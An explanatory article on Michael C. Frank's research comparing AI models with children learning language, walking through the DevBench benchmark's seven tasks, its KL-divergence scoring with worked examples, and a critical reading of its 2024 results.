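# Michael C. Frank and DevBench: comparing AI models with children's language development

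## Why Frank compares models with children

DevBench is a set of standard tests for comparing AI models with children who are learning language. Alvin Tan, Michael C. Frank, a developmental psychologist who studies how children learn language, and six colleagues at Stanford University built it. They described it in *DevBench* (2024), which was selected for an oral presentation at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The team wanted to know how closely the path a model takes in learning language resembles a child's. They gave models seven language tasks for which they had children's and adults' answers, and compared the models' answers with the human ones, including the wrong answers.

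The models are vision–language models, which are trained on images together with text so that they can relate the two. One type, the similarity model, scores how well an image and a piece of text match. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It converts the image and the text into two long lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Given a photograph of a dog, CLIP should produce a higher score for "dog" than for "spoon". Another type, the generation model, writes text about an image, so a researcher can ask a model such as LLaVA a question about a picture and read the reply.

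Models of both types improve gradually during training, and developers sometimes save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can use these checkpoints to test the same model early, midway and late in training, much as a psychologist tests children at ages one, three and five. Tan and colleagues did this with OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP.

### The data gap

Frank (2023) had laid out the reasons for such a comparison the year before, in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. He started from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from far more language than any person hears. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. By Frank's figures, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, learned from about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, from about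 10¹².

Frank took a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the speech produced around a child, which adds up to 60 million words by the fifth birthday. Children who hear little speech may get a tenth of that. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, and a literate 20-year-old may have taken in 400 million words in all.

So GPT-3 had over a thousand times as much language as the 20-year-old reader, and Chinchilla had roughly 170,000 times as much as the five-year-old who hears little. Tokens are a bit shorter than words, but this makes no difference at this scale. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, a notice about work by other psychologists, reports that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's million words a month, that comes to about 1.1 trillion words, close to the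 size of Chinchilla's training set.

This is a puzzle because children learn so well from so little language. Even a child who hears few words can learn the rules of a new board game at school, whereas models trained on human amounts of text produced, in Frank's judgement in 2023, incoherent autocomplete at best. He still held this view in August 2026, when he told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing around 10 to 30 million words, and that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). His remark is about one old design, from 2019, and others may do better with the same amount of text. Participants in the BabyLM Challenge try to find out by training models on what Wilcox and colleagues (2025) describe as the amount of data available to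 a typical human learner.

Frank offers three explanations for the gap, which could all be true. Evolution may have given children "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or brain wiring that lets them acquire such knowledge fast. Children also hear language while they see, touch and taste the things people are talking about, so they can connect the word "cup" with actual cups. Psychologists call this grounding. And much of the language children hear comes in conversations they take part in, often in short sentences that an adult has simplified for them.

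For the social explanation, Frank points to the success of chatbots that developers have trained with human feedback. This seems thin support. Developers apply the feedback after a model has already gone through its hundreds of billions of words, so it bears on how the model replies and hardly at all on how much text the model needed. Grounding is easier to investigate, and vision–language models are an obvious place to look: if pairing words with sights is a large part of what makes children efficient, models that get both might learn in a more childlike way than models that get text alone. (They might also not. CLIP and its relatives train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, so even a very childlike CLIP would not be an efficient one.)

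Frank then questioned the gap itself. Researchers can say that one learner needs a thousand times more language than another only if they have checked that both reached the same point, and in 2023 hardly anybody had. Developers tested language models on complex reasoning problems, while psychologists gave children simple tasks with plenty of support, so some of the apparent difference might come from the tests. Frank asked for "synchronized evaluation" of children and models, along with good evidence that a model had solved a task rather than memorised the answers in training. He named two early attempts: MEWL, a set of word-learning tasks, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of social-understanding tasks.

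Most experiments with young children involve more than language, so researchers cannot run them on a text-only model. A vision–language model makes it possible to run at least those that use pictures.

Frank did not expect better testing to eliminate the gap. Human adults pass most of the tests that developers set for language models, despite having heard only a tiny fraction as much language. But without matched tests, researchers cannot tell how much of the gap is real.

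### Borrowing from the study of infants

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) proposed that AI researchers borrow methods from developmental psychology. He wrote that language models do remarkable things, but that it is unclear what abstractions lie behind their behaviour. He likened the situation to first contact with aliens, and observed that researchers in his own field had long studied "another kind of alien intelligence: human children". Infants cannot say what they understand, so psychologists have spent decades designing tests that let them infer it from where infants look or reach, and rule out other reasons for the behaviour.

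That second step is the hard one, and it can take a long time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, which took up Frank's comparison. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one episode a second shape pushed the climber up, and in another a third shape pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that babies prefer those who help.

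In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the helping episode. When they changed which episode included the bounce, infants tended to choose the character from that episode, and when both included it, the choices split evenly. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new puppet show had made the climber's goal hard to see. In 2024 a team across 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper. A researcher who relied only on the first striking result would have credited babies with a social preference that the largest test does not support.

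In a Twitter thread in April 2023, Frank (2023) turned habits of this kind into ground rules for anyone who wants to claim that a language model has some ability:

- Use many test items and many runs of the model, dozens of each at the bare minimum.
- Word the task in several ways, because both children and models can pass or fail depending on how the tester frames it.
- Give an argument that the task measures the ability in question.
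- Include a control condition that is the same in every respect except that ability.
- Use items that are not in the training data.

His example of a control comes from research on theory of mind, the understanding that other people have beliefs of their own. A psychologist may compare a story about a person with a false belief to one about an out-of-date photograph, which calls for much the same reasoning but doesn't involve a mind. Frank also asked his readers to imagine testing people the way models are usually tested. Nobody would ask one stranger a single question about graph colouring and conclude from the answer what people in general can compute.

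### Task demands

The rule about wording is based on an old problem in child psychology. A test can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. The child may have to remember several things at once, hold back a tempting response, or understand the question. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months will look towards a named object well before they can talk, so a test that required them to say the word would score their knowledge as zero.

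Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding format, using 13 openly available text models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

For two kinds of reasoning they compared production with forced choice. In production the model writes out its own answer. In forced choice the researchers list a few possible answers and check to which of them the model assigns the highest probability. The first ability was analogical reasoning, with patterns of digits to complete. The second was reflective reasoning, with trick problems such as this one: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (The answer that springs to mind is $3. The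 right one is $1.50.)

The researchers tested two language abilities: predicting the last word of a passage, and telling a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They tested each ability both with a metalinguistic question (a question about language) and by reading the model's probabilities directly. For the grammar task, they asked the model which sentence was more correct, then compared this method with checking which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

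For three of the four abilities, Hu and Frank measured the cost of the harder format as a difference in log odds:

demand gap = ln[*p*ₑ / (1 − *p*ₑ)] − ln[*p*ₕ / (1 − *p*ₕ)]

Here *p*ₑ is the share of correct answers in the easier format and *p*ₕ is the share in the harder one. A model that answered 80% of questions correctly in forced choice and 50% in production would have a gap of ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. For word prediction, they used the difference in the log probability of the correct word.

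The gap between the two formats was generally widest for the small models and shrank as the models grew. If small models simply lacked the abilities, they would do about equally badly in both formats. The interaction between model size and format was significant for analogical reasoning (*z* = 2.631, *p* = 0.009), word prediction and, only just, grammaticality (*p* = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. In the Pythia family of models, the gap barely changed with size on several of the tests. Hu and Frank suspect that this is because Pythia's training set was about a tenth the size of the others'.

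The amount of training had a similar effect to model size. Across ten checkpoints of a single model, OLMo 7B, analogical reasoning and word prediction appeared earlier in training with the easier formats than with the harder ones. A researcher who used only the harder formats would have concluded that both abilities emerged later than they did.

Hu and Frank warn against taking the parallel with children literally. They do not claim that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 is a model of a young child and the 70-billion version a model of an adult. Size and training time are just convenient stand-ins for whatever resources help a model cope with a demanding test. Child psychology's caution about interpreting failure does apply to models. If a toddler points at a picture while a model has to write a sentence, the difference in format alone may explain why the model does worse.

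### What an adult test score leaves out

On the trick problems that tested reflective reasoning, larger models did not score better than small ones because they gave the tempting wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, which counted as a success in forced choice. But they gave a much higher probability to some third, atypical answer that the forced choice did not offer. This matters for DevBench because a small model could score well on those problems without reasoning well, and only someone who checked the probabilities of all its answers would notice.

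An accuracy score doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Suppose two models are tested on many items like matching the word "kitten" to one of four pictures, a kitten, a puppy, a chair and a shoe, and both choose correctly 80% of the time. When the first model is wrong, it picks the puppy, as a toddler might. The second picks the puppy, the chair and the shoe equally often. The first model is much more like a child, even though both have the same score.

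Adult tests are also limited because they measure only the end result of learning. *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories* (2025) mentions one group who used Piaget's theory of child development to estimate that models like GPT-4o have the cognitive abilities of a 20-year-old. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show whether the model resembled a four-year-old at any point in its training. The same survey mentions another group who asked whether models' gains over the course of training track the growth of children's abilities, which is much closer to what Frank wants to know.

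Answering such a question requires data from children of several ages, because no single score represents all children. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Zettersten and colleagues (2026) analysed data from many separate studies and found that children's recognition of spoken words improves continuously from infancy through age five, closely tracking their vocabulary growth. A model might resemble a two-year-old on one task and a five-year-old on another, or not resemble children of any age.

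When Tan, Frank and colleagues designed DevBench, researchers were already training models on smaller and more childlike data, but they often scored those models on adult-level benchmarks that covered few language abilities and offered no human answers for comparison. The team set four requirements for something better:

1. The tasks should cover a wide range of difficulty. If every item is easy, a fully trained model gets everything right and its errors disappear, and if every item is hard, toddlers and early checkpoints can only guess.
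2. They should test several levels of language. DevBench covers words, sentence structure and meaning, since a model could be childlike in its vocabulary and quite unlike a child in its grammar.
3. There should be data from children on the same tasks, so that nobody has to guess from adult answers what a child would have done.
4. The testing method should be closely similar for models and humans. Young children can answer by looking or pointing, which spares them the memory and motor control that speech requires, and a similarity model can do something comparable when a researcher has it score each picture against the word.

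## How DevBench measures similarity to human answers

Two of DevBench's seven tasks test single words, two test grammar and three test meaning. The table shows what people do in each task and what a similarity model receives instead.

| Task | What the person does | What a similarity model receives | Data from children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking-while-listening | Sees two pictures and hears a word, while researchers record where the person looks | The word and both pictures | Yes, from three earlier studies |
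| Visual vocabulary | Hears a word and picks one of four pictures | The word and all four pictures | Yes |
| Test for Reception of Grammar | Hears a sentence and picks one of four pictures | The sentence and all four pictures | Yes |
| Winoground | Sees a picture with a caption and judges whether they match | Two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order | None |
| Word association | Hears or reads a word and gives the first word that comes to mind | Words only | Yes, from a 1966 collection |
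| Infant visual categorisation | Looks freely at two pictures side by side | Pictures only | 24 infants aged 4 months, 24 aged 10 months and 25 aged 19 months |
| THINGS | Sees three pictures and picks the odd one out | Pictures only | None |

In the first four tasks, the model gives each pairing of picture and text a matching score. Of the three meaning tasks, word association uses only the part of the model that handles text, and the last two use only the part that handles pictures. Those two therefore involve no language when a model takes them, and they test whether a model that learned from captioned pictures sorts visible things the way people do.

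Winoground and THINGS each have answers from only one group of adults, so a model's results on them can't show whether its answers are closer to a four-year-old's or a ten-year-old's.

### Where the human answers come from

Because infants in the looking-while-listening task don't choose a picture, DevBench uses the share of time they spend looking at the named picture in place of the share of correct answers. A baby who knows the word "dog" will still glance at the other picture, so these shares tend to be closer to 50% than those from a pointing test would be.

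Looking times also supply the data for infant categorisation, in a different way. Spriet, Abassi and colleagues, in *Visual object categorization in infancy*, showed infants pictures from eight categories, among them human faces, animal bodies and small man-made objects. There were 36 kinds of pair: 28 that combined two categories and eight that stayed within one. The researchers assumed that infants would look for about the same time at two things that seemed alike to them. The bigger the difference in looking time, the more different the two things presumably seemed. (One passage in *DevBench* refers to 14-month-olds, but the study had no such group.)

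At 4 months, infants mostly looked at whatever stood out. At 10 months, their looking separated animate things from inanimate ones, and by 19 months it reflected several finer categories. But when Spriet and colleagues made every object fill the same number of pixels in a second experiment, 4-month-olds also separated animate from inanimate. A model that resembles the 4-month-olds in the first experiment may therefore share little with them beyond a sensitivity to size.

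The Winoground data have a different limitation. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) collected pairs of captions for *Winoground*, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", with a picture for each. Crowdworkers saw one picture and one caption at a time and answered yes or no. Nobody chose between two pictures, so a human response pattern for this task has to be derived by comparing how often people accepted each combination. At least ten people judged each combination, and with only ten answers, one careless click changes the acceptance rate by ten percentage points.

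Many of the 400 items in the original set are hard for reasons unrelated to word order, such as a crucial detail that is small or blurry. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) reviewed them all and found 171 without such complications. DevBench uses this subset. *DevBench* also gives 171 as the number of participants, which looks like the item count entered in the wrong column.

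For word association, the team transcribed children's answers from a collection that Entwisle published in 1966 and dropped the idiosyncratic ones. The adult answers come from the Florida Free Association Norms. If a model is closer to adults than to children on this task, some of the difference may be due to the use of two separate collections. When the team released the code for *DevBench*, the human data for visual vocabulary and the grammar test were still under embargo, so outsiders could not yet check everything.

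### Turning scores into a response pattern

People's answers to an item can be written as shares, such as 70% for one picture and 20% for another. Similarity models produce raw scores, and their scales differ. One model's scores for four pictures might run from 20 to 28 and another's from 0.1 to 0.4. To compare a model with people, the researchers first have to convert its scores into shares that add up to 1.

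They do this with the softmax function. If the model gives option *j* the score *s*ⱼ, its share of the model's answers is

*q*ⱼ = exp(*β* × *s*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*β* × *s*ₘ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the options. The number *β* sets how sharply the model favours its top choice. With a large *β*, nearly the whole share goes to the option with the highest score. With a small one, the options come out almost equal.

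The next step is to measure how far these shares are from the human shares, *h*ⱼ. DevBench uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

*D* = Σⱼ *h*ⱼ × ln(*h*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

The measure is zero if the human and model shares are identical and grows as they move apart. It weights each answer by its human share, so a model is penalized heavily for nearly ruling out an answer that many people give.

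All this leaves *β* undecided. If the researchers fixed it at some value, a model could look unlike people merely because its scores happened to run on a narrow scale. Instead they try different values and keep the one that brings the model closest to the human answers, averaged over all the trials of the task:

*D*\* = min over *β* of the average of *D* across trials

This is the softmax-optimised KL divergence, and lower values mean that the model's response pattern is more human-like. It depends only on the relative spacing of the model's scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result, because the best *β* becomes ten times smaller. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect either, because it cancels out in the softmax.

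### A worked example

In an invented example, a vocabulary item has four pictures: the target, something close to it in meaning, something further away and something unrelated. People's answers split 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. Model A scores the pictures 28, 26, 22 and 20, and model B scores them 28, 20, 22 and 26. Both score the target highest, so both get the item right.

The best *β* for a single item is the one at which the model's average score, weighted by the model's own shares, equals its average score weighted by the human shares. (This follows from setting the derivative of *D* to zero.) For model A the human-weighted average is 26.92, and a *β* of about 0.41 reproduces it. For model B the average is 25.96, and the best *β* is about 0.22. The resulting shares are:

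| | Target | Close | Far | Unrelated | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
| Model A | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Model A makes much the same errors as people. Model B ranks the unrelated picture second, though hardly anyone picks it. No value of *β* can correct this, because a positive *β* never changes the order of the options. A higher value would bring B's share for the target closer to 0.70, but it would also reduce the share for the close picture, which a fifth of people chose, to almost zero. The best available compromise is to spread B's probabilities more evenly across the options.

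DevBench is stricter than this example because it fits one *β* to a whole task. If a second item used a word so obscure that people guessed evenly among the four pictures, and model A again gave those pictures 28, 26, 22 and 20, a *β* of 0.41 would make the model far too confident on that item. The best shared value would be about 0.16, and A's average divergence over the two items would be 0.15, compared with about 0.01 if each item had its own *β*. To do well, a model needs scores that are more widely spaced for words people know than for words they don't.

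### Why the score has a ceiling

If *β* is zero, the scores drop out of the formula and every option gets the same share. The model is then guessing evenly. Since zero is always available when the researchers look for the best *β*, no model can end up further from people than even guessing is. For an item with *k* options, that distance is

ceiling = ln *k* − *H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *h*ⱼ × ln *h*ⱼ

*H* is the entropy of the human answers, a measure of how spread out they are. In the worked example the ceiling is 0.52, so model B, at 0.31, has still captured something about people's answers. The ceiling for a whole task is the average of the ceilings for its trials.

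The ceiling depends only on the people's answers. If everyone picks the target from four pictures, it is ln 4, or about 1.39. If a group of toddlers splits 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 on the item above, it is only 0.07. A model that knows nothing would then score 0.07 against the toddlers and 0.52 against the older group, so it would seem to resemble toddlers, but only because their answers are close to guesses.

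Looking times make this worse. If infants spend 65% of the time looking at the named picture and 35% looking at the other, the ceiling is below 0.05, so good and bad models all score between zero and that ceiling.

The effect seems to be present in the results reported in *DevBench*. The vocabulary scores of weak models cluster around a few values, such as 0.47, 0.66 and 1.18, as one would expect of models at the ceiling. So a raw divergence means little unless the reader knows how far the human group was from guessing. Dividing by the ceiling would help, and in the worked example it would put model A at 4% of the possible distance and model B at 61%.

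### What the scores are supposed to represent

*DevBench* cautions that the measure assumes a model's scores reflect real uncertainty. If a model scores the kitten only slightly higher than the puppy for the word "kitten", it should be a model that could easily have chosen the puppy. Developers don't necessarily train models to have this property. The shared *β* can correct a model that is uniformly overconfident, but not one that is overconfident about animals and underconfident about tools.

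The human answers are also ambiguous. If 70% of children pick the kitten, perhaps every child is 70% sure of the answer, or perhaps most are certain and the rest have never heard the word. Both cases produce the same shares. A model's shares come from a single network, so a close match shows that the model's uncertainty resembles disagreement within a group of people, but not that any individual child is equally uncertain.

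### Comparing maps of similarity

The infant categorisation and THINGS tasks have no correct option, so the researchers compare models with people using representational similarity analysis, which starts from judgements of how alike items are.

Suppose that people rate the difference between a dog and a cat as 1, between a dog and a car as 8, and between a cat and a car as 9. A model converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the distances between its lists are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The two sets of distances are on different scales, but they rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.999, so the relative differences between the three things are almost the same for the model as for people. If the model's lists for the dog and the car had been the closest pair, the correlation would have been much lower.

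The advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to work out which number inside a model corresponds to which part of a person's mind. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method, describes the same advantage for comparing brain regions, species and computer models, since researchers can correlate their maps directly.

For the infants, the map consists of the differences in looking time between categories. Each infant saw different examples, so the group's map can show how categories relate, such as animal faces and small man-made objects, but not individual pictures. For THINGS, the map comes from the odd-one-out choices. If people shown a spoon, a fork and a third picture usually remove the third, the spoon and the fork are close on the map.

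A higher correlation means more similarity, whereas a higher KL divergence means less. A model whose distances are unrelated to people's has a correlation of about zero, however noisy the human data are, but KL divergence has no such fixed value for an unrelated model.

### Two baselines

Even a perfect model of human behaviour would not reach a divergence of zero or a correlation of one, because the human data contain chance variation. To estimate this variation, the team split the participants into halves and compared the two. The result shows how closely two groups of the same kind of people resemble each other.

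This split-half baseline is a useful guide but not a strict limit, because each half has fewer participants than the full group and is therefore noisier. With four options and 200 people answering an item, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.03 between the halves. A model that matched the underlying shares exactly would diverge from the full group by less than 0.01, beating the human baseline simply because its shares contain no sampling noise.

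The researchers also ran untrained networks with random weights. On the picture-choice tasks, such a network should score near the ceiling, since its scores have no systematic connection with the words. The untrained networks are more informative for the similarity maps. Two pictures with similar colours and outlines can produce similar numbers even in a random network, and animals tend to look more like other animals than like furniture. Some of a trained model's resemblance to infants could come from this visual similarity alone, and comparing the model with an untrained network shows how much learning has added.

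### Scoring generation models

A generation model has no built-in matching score to put into the softmax, but researchers can build one in several ways from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word. They might show the model one picture, ask whether the word fits, and take the probability of "yes". Or they might take the probability that the model would produce the word when describing the picture.

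The team scored generation models by two methods, which gave very different results. In *DevBench*, TinyLLaVA, a small relative of LLaVA, has a vocabulary accuracy of 0.958 by one method and 0.462 by the other. Guessing among four pictures would give 0.25. The model, words and pictures were the same both times, so someone who saw only the lower figure would underestimate TinyLLaVA's vocabulary. Hu and Frank's warning about task demands applies here.

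Fitting *β* doesn't help with this problem. Accuracy depends only on which picture gets the highest score, so the two methods must have ranked the pictures differently on a large share of the items. The similarity models avoid the problem because each comes with its own score, but this makes any comparison between the two types of model partly a comparison of scoring methods. *LEVANTE-bench*, a later benchmark (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), instead counts the answers a model gives over repeated runs, with a little smoothing and no fitted *β*.

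## What the 2024 tests found

*DevBench* tested nine similarity models and found that the more accurate ones also had more human-like response patterns. The correlation between accuracy and similarity to humans ranged from 0.82 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The strongest models included CLIP-large, a big version of OpenAI's CLIP. The weakest was CVCL, a network trained on video filmed from a single child's point of view.

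### Accurate models and human-like models

Some of this relation follows from the way people answer. On the vocabulary task, a model close to guessing has a divergence of about 1.17 from adults and about 0.47 from the youngest age bin. By the formula for the ceiling, the adults' answers have an average entropy of about 0.22, roughly what one would see if 96% of them picked the same picture on every item. For the youngest children it is about 0.92, which corresponds to 71% picking the same picture. (These figures are calculations from the published tables, as are the percentages and the correlations for particular age groups below. *DevBench* does not report them.)

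If nearly every adult picks the target, a model can resemble adults only by picking it too. Accuracy and similarity to adults are then almost the same measurement and should correlate strongly. On this task they correlate at 0.99, even without CVCL. Young children make many more errors, so their answers are a better test of whether accurate models also make human-like mistakes. For the youngest bin, the correlation without CVCL is only 0.57, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

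On looking-while-listening, the other models have similar accuracy, and CVCL is far below them. A straight line will always fit one tight cluster and one distant point quite well, even if there is no correlation within the cluster. Without CVCL, there is hardly any variation in accuracy to correlate with other measures.

The team also excluded one outlier, Google's SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, from the correlations. SigLIP chose the right picture for 92.4% of the vocabulary items, but its divergence was 0.612, more than half of what a guessing model would score, even against adults.

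SigLIP's wrong answers don't fully explain its high divergence. As a rough guide, suppose people always picked the target, while a model picked it 92.4% of the time and its top choice always beat the other three pictures by the same margin, whether right or wrong. With the best *β*, that model's divergence would be about 0.35. SigLIP's was much higher, perhaps because its margins vary between items in a way that no single *β* can correct. The search for *β* may also have stopped before reaching the best value for SigLIP, whose scores could be on an unusual scale.

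If the margins are the cause, SigLIP is the most interesting of the nine models, because it gets the answers right without answering like a person. The team built the metric to detect this difference. Including SigLIP, an exception to the pattern, lowers the correlation for adults on vocabulary to 0.82, which is still high.

### Weaker models and younger children

*DevBench* also reports that weaker models looked more like younger children. The evidence is a statistical interaction, estimated at −0.057 (standard error 0.003), which measures how much the advantage of better models changes with the age of the people they are compared with. The estimate is nineteen times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be noise, but the metric itself could still produce the effect.

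Two models make it possible to check. ViLT was much further from adults than CLIP-large was, and only slightly further from the youngest children:

| Vocabulary task | Youngest age bin | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of a model near chance | about 0.47 | about 1.17 |
| ViLT | 0.248 | 0.460 |
| CLIP-large | 0.216 | 0.113 |
| ViLT as a share of the near-chance score | 53% | 39% |
| CLIP-large as a share of the near-chance score | 46% | 10% |

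Once the scores are divided by the near-chance score, ViLT is relatively closer to adults than to the youngest children. It seems childlike in the raw scores because its divergence from the youngest children is about half its divergence from adults, but a model that had learned nothing would show an even bigger contrast.

Part of the interaction remains after this correction. CLIP-large's corrected lead over ViLT is 7 percentage points for the youngest children and 30 for adults. The adult lead is therefore about four times as large, down from about eleven times in the raw scores. Whatever makes CLIP-large the better model still brings it closer to adults in particular.

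Neither calculation makes the weak model a better match for a young child. CLIP-large is also closer than ViLT to the youngest bin, though it is still only about halfway between guessing and the children's answers. Fitting *β* can lower CLIP-large's confidence, but it can't add information about which words and pictures confuse a small child.

Later evidence is mixed. In 2026, Tan and colleagues compared newer models with children for LEVANTE-bench. The smallest models matched lower-ability children in maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind. On vocabulary, how closely a model matched the children depended on the model and varied little with their ability.

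### OpenCLIP during training

The team also measured how similar OpenCLIP was to people at 32 checkpoints during training, because comparing finished models can't show how they developed. The similarity rose on vocabulary, the grammar test and Winoground. On vocabulary, the model resembled children earlier in training and adults later.

Of all the results, OpenCLIP's shift during training from resembling children to resembling adults looks most like a child growing up. The early resemblance to children was unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing already scores closer to them than to adults. OpenCLIP did not have to become more like adults later, since it could have stalled or come to resemble every age group at the same rate. But adults rarely make mistakes on this task, so growing more like them may mean little more than learning the words.

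The checkpoints don't literally correspond to ages either. CLIP's training set had 400 million captioned pictures. One thirty-second of a set that size is 12.5 million captions, or 125 million words at ten words each. A model may pass through a childlike stage at that point, but it has already been trained on about twice as many words as Frank allows for a child's first five years.

On other tasks, more training did not make OpenCLIP more human-like. Its similarity to people stayed flat on word association, changed irregularly on infant categorisation, and fell on THINGS, the odd-one-out task.

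The metric probably doesn't explain the drop on THINGS, because the team measured similarity there with a correlation, which has no ceiling to distort the result. OpenCLIP got worse at sorting pictures the way adults do as it got better at matching pictures with words. Captions may be responsible, since they often mention a brand, a place or a style of photograph. A model that learns to tell captions apart has to use these details, but a person comparing a spoon with a fork ignores them. This explanation is a guess, but the drop is good evidence that training on more captioned pictures doesn't make a model more human-like in every respect.

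### A model trained on one child's video

CVCL had the most childlike training of the nine models. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained it on recordings from one child's head-mounted camera, pairing the images with what people said. If grounding in everyday experience makes children efficient learners, CVCL's results might show some sign of it.

CVCL was near chance on the word and grammar tasks, but on infant categorisation its correlation with the infants' looking times was 0.138, the highest of any trained model. This result alone does not show that a model trained on what a baby sees will learn to categorise as babies do.

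The baselines make this hard to believe. The untrained network reached 0.246 on the same task, doing better than CVCL and every other trained model. It nearly matched the human baseline of 0.251, which measures how well data from one half of the infants predicted data from the other half.

The differences are also small for data of this size. A single correlation across the 36 kinds of pair that Spriet and colleagues used has a standard error of about 0.17. Averaging over the three age groups could reduce that to about 0.10 at best. CVCL's 0.138 may not differ from zero, and it is too imprecise to rank CVCL above the other trained models.

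At 4 months, the infants' looking correlated with the image's size (0.315), elongation (−0.321) and compactness (0.208), but not significantly with the categories that adults use. The two kinds of picture they preferred, human faces and big inanimate objects, also took up the most pixels. A random network's output reflects size and outline too, so it could resemble the infants' looking without any knowledge of faces or objects.

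This explanation works less well for older infants. At 10 and 19 months, size, elongation, compactness and colour did not significantly predict where infants looked. But Spriet and colleagues also compared the infants' maps with brain scans of adults. At 19 months, the average correlation was 0.182 for the early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, and 0.110 and 0.133 for two areas that process whole objects. Simple visual resemblance may still have contributed to the older infants' maps in ways that the four measures missed.

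Looking times may also be a poor guide to what infants can tell apart. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues scanned the brains of awake infants as they looked at pictures from 12 categories. In the 101 two-month-olds with usable scans, activity in high-level visual areas already differed between the categories, and between animate and inanimate things. In looking-time tests, 4-month-olds had shown the animate-inanimate distinction only when the images were the same size.

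The scans were also more consistent than the looking times in *DevBench*. Maps from two halves of the two-month-olds correlated at 0.741 in those visual areas, after a standard correction for splitting the sample. The baseline for *DevBench*'s looking times was 0.251. O'Doherty and colleagues also found that a deep neural network's map resembled the infants' brain maps. A model could therefore have much in common with infants in how it processes images and still score low on *DevBench*'s infant task.

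CVCL's near-chance scores on words have several possible causes. One child's recordings contain far less material than the web, and CVCL can't learn a word that never comes up in them. Later benchmark designers tried to solve the problem of test words missing from the training data. The recordings are also messier than captioned pictures. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), Tan, Frank and colleagues used CLIP to score how well the speech in videos of children's experience matched what was in view at the time. After checking that CLIP's scores were related to human judgements, they found a weaker match than in COCO and Flickr, two collections of captioned photographs used to train vision–language models.

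An adult who asks "Where are your shoes?" is probably not looking at the shoes, and neither is the child. Tan, Frank and colleagues suspect that they would recover some good matches by allowing a couple of seconds before or after each utterance, since the shoes may come into view shortly afterwards. A child can connect the word with the shoes across that delay, but a model that learns only from simultaneous pairs can't. CVCL's scores may therefore reflect how it learns as much as the recordings it learned from.

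### Tasks that barely separate the models

On word association, every model scored 0.495, including the untrained network. CLIP-large was trained on a vast number of captions and must have learned more about which words go together than the untrained network, so the fault is probably in the measure rather than the models. The best *β* may have been close to zero for all of them, which would make every model equivalent to even guessing. OpenCLIP's flat line on this task is then no evidence about its development, because the score doesn't distinguish trained models from untrained ones.

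Winoground separates the models only slightly better. Their divergences ranged from 0.250 to 0.259, a difference of 0.009, whereas ViLT and CLIP-large differ by 0.347 on vocabulary when compared with adults. OpenCLIP became more similar to people on Winoground during training, but the change can't have been large if nine finished models of very different quality are this close together. Human-like answers on this task would be good evidence that a model understands sentence structure, but the scores are too close together to show which models, if any, come near to answering as people do.

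With those two tasks set aside and the infant task in doubt because of the untrained network, *DevBench* can distinguish between models mostly through vocabulary, the grammar test and THINGS. Looking-while-listening shows little except that CVCL is weak.

### Ambiguous items and other limits

The team also examined individual items on which models and people disagreed. Some were ambiguous, such as "horn" and "lollipop". "Horn" can mean a goat's horn or a brass instrument, and the web captions used to train a model may contain the two senses in different proportions from the language a child encounters. A model that picks the "wrong" picture may therefore still have learned the word.

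Such items can raise KL divergence sharply. Suppose that 90% of people choose one picture, and the model gives it a share of 0.05 and puts 0.85 on another. The divergence for that item is about 2.5. In a test of 100 items, five like it would add about 0.12 to the average, which is more than CLIP-large's divergence from adults. A few ambiguous words could therefore change the ranking of two good models.

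The authors list the small number of items as a limitation and note that the data are mostly in English. Children learning other languages face different problems, such as mastering a dozen word endings where English uses word order, so a model that resembles English-speaking children may not resemble others.

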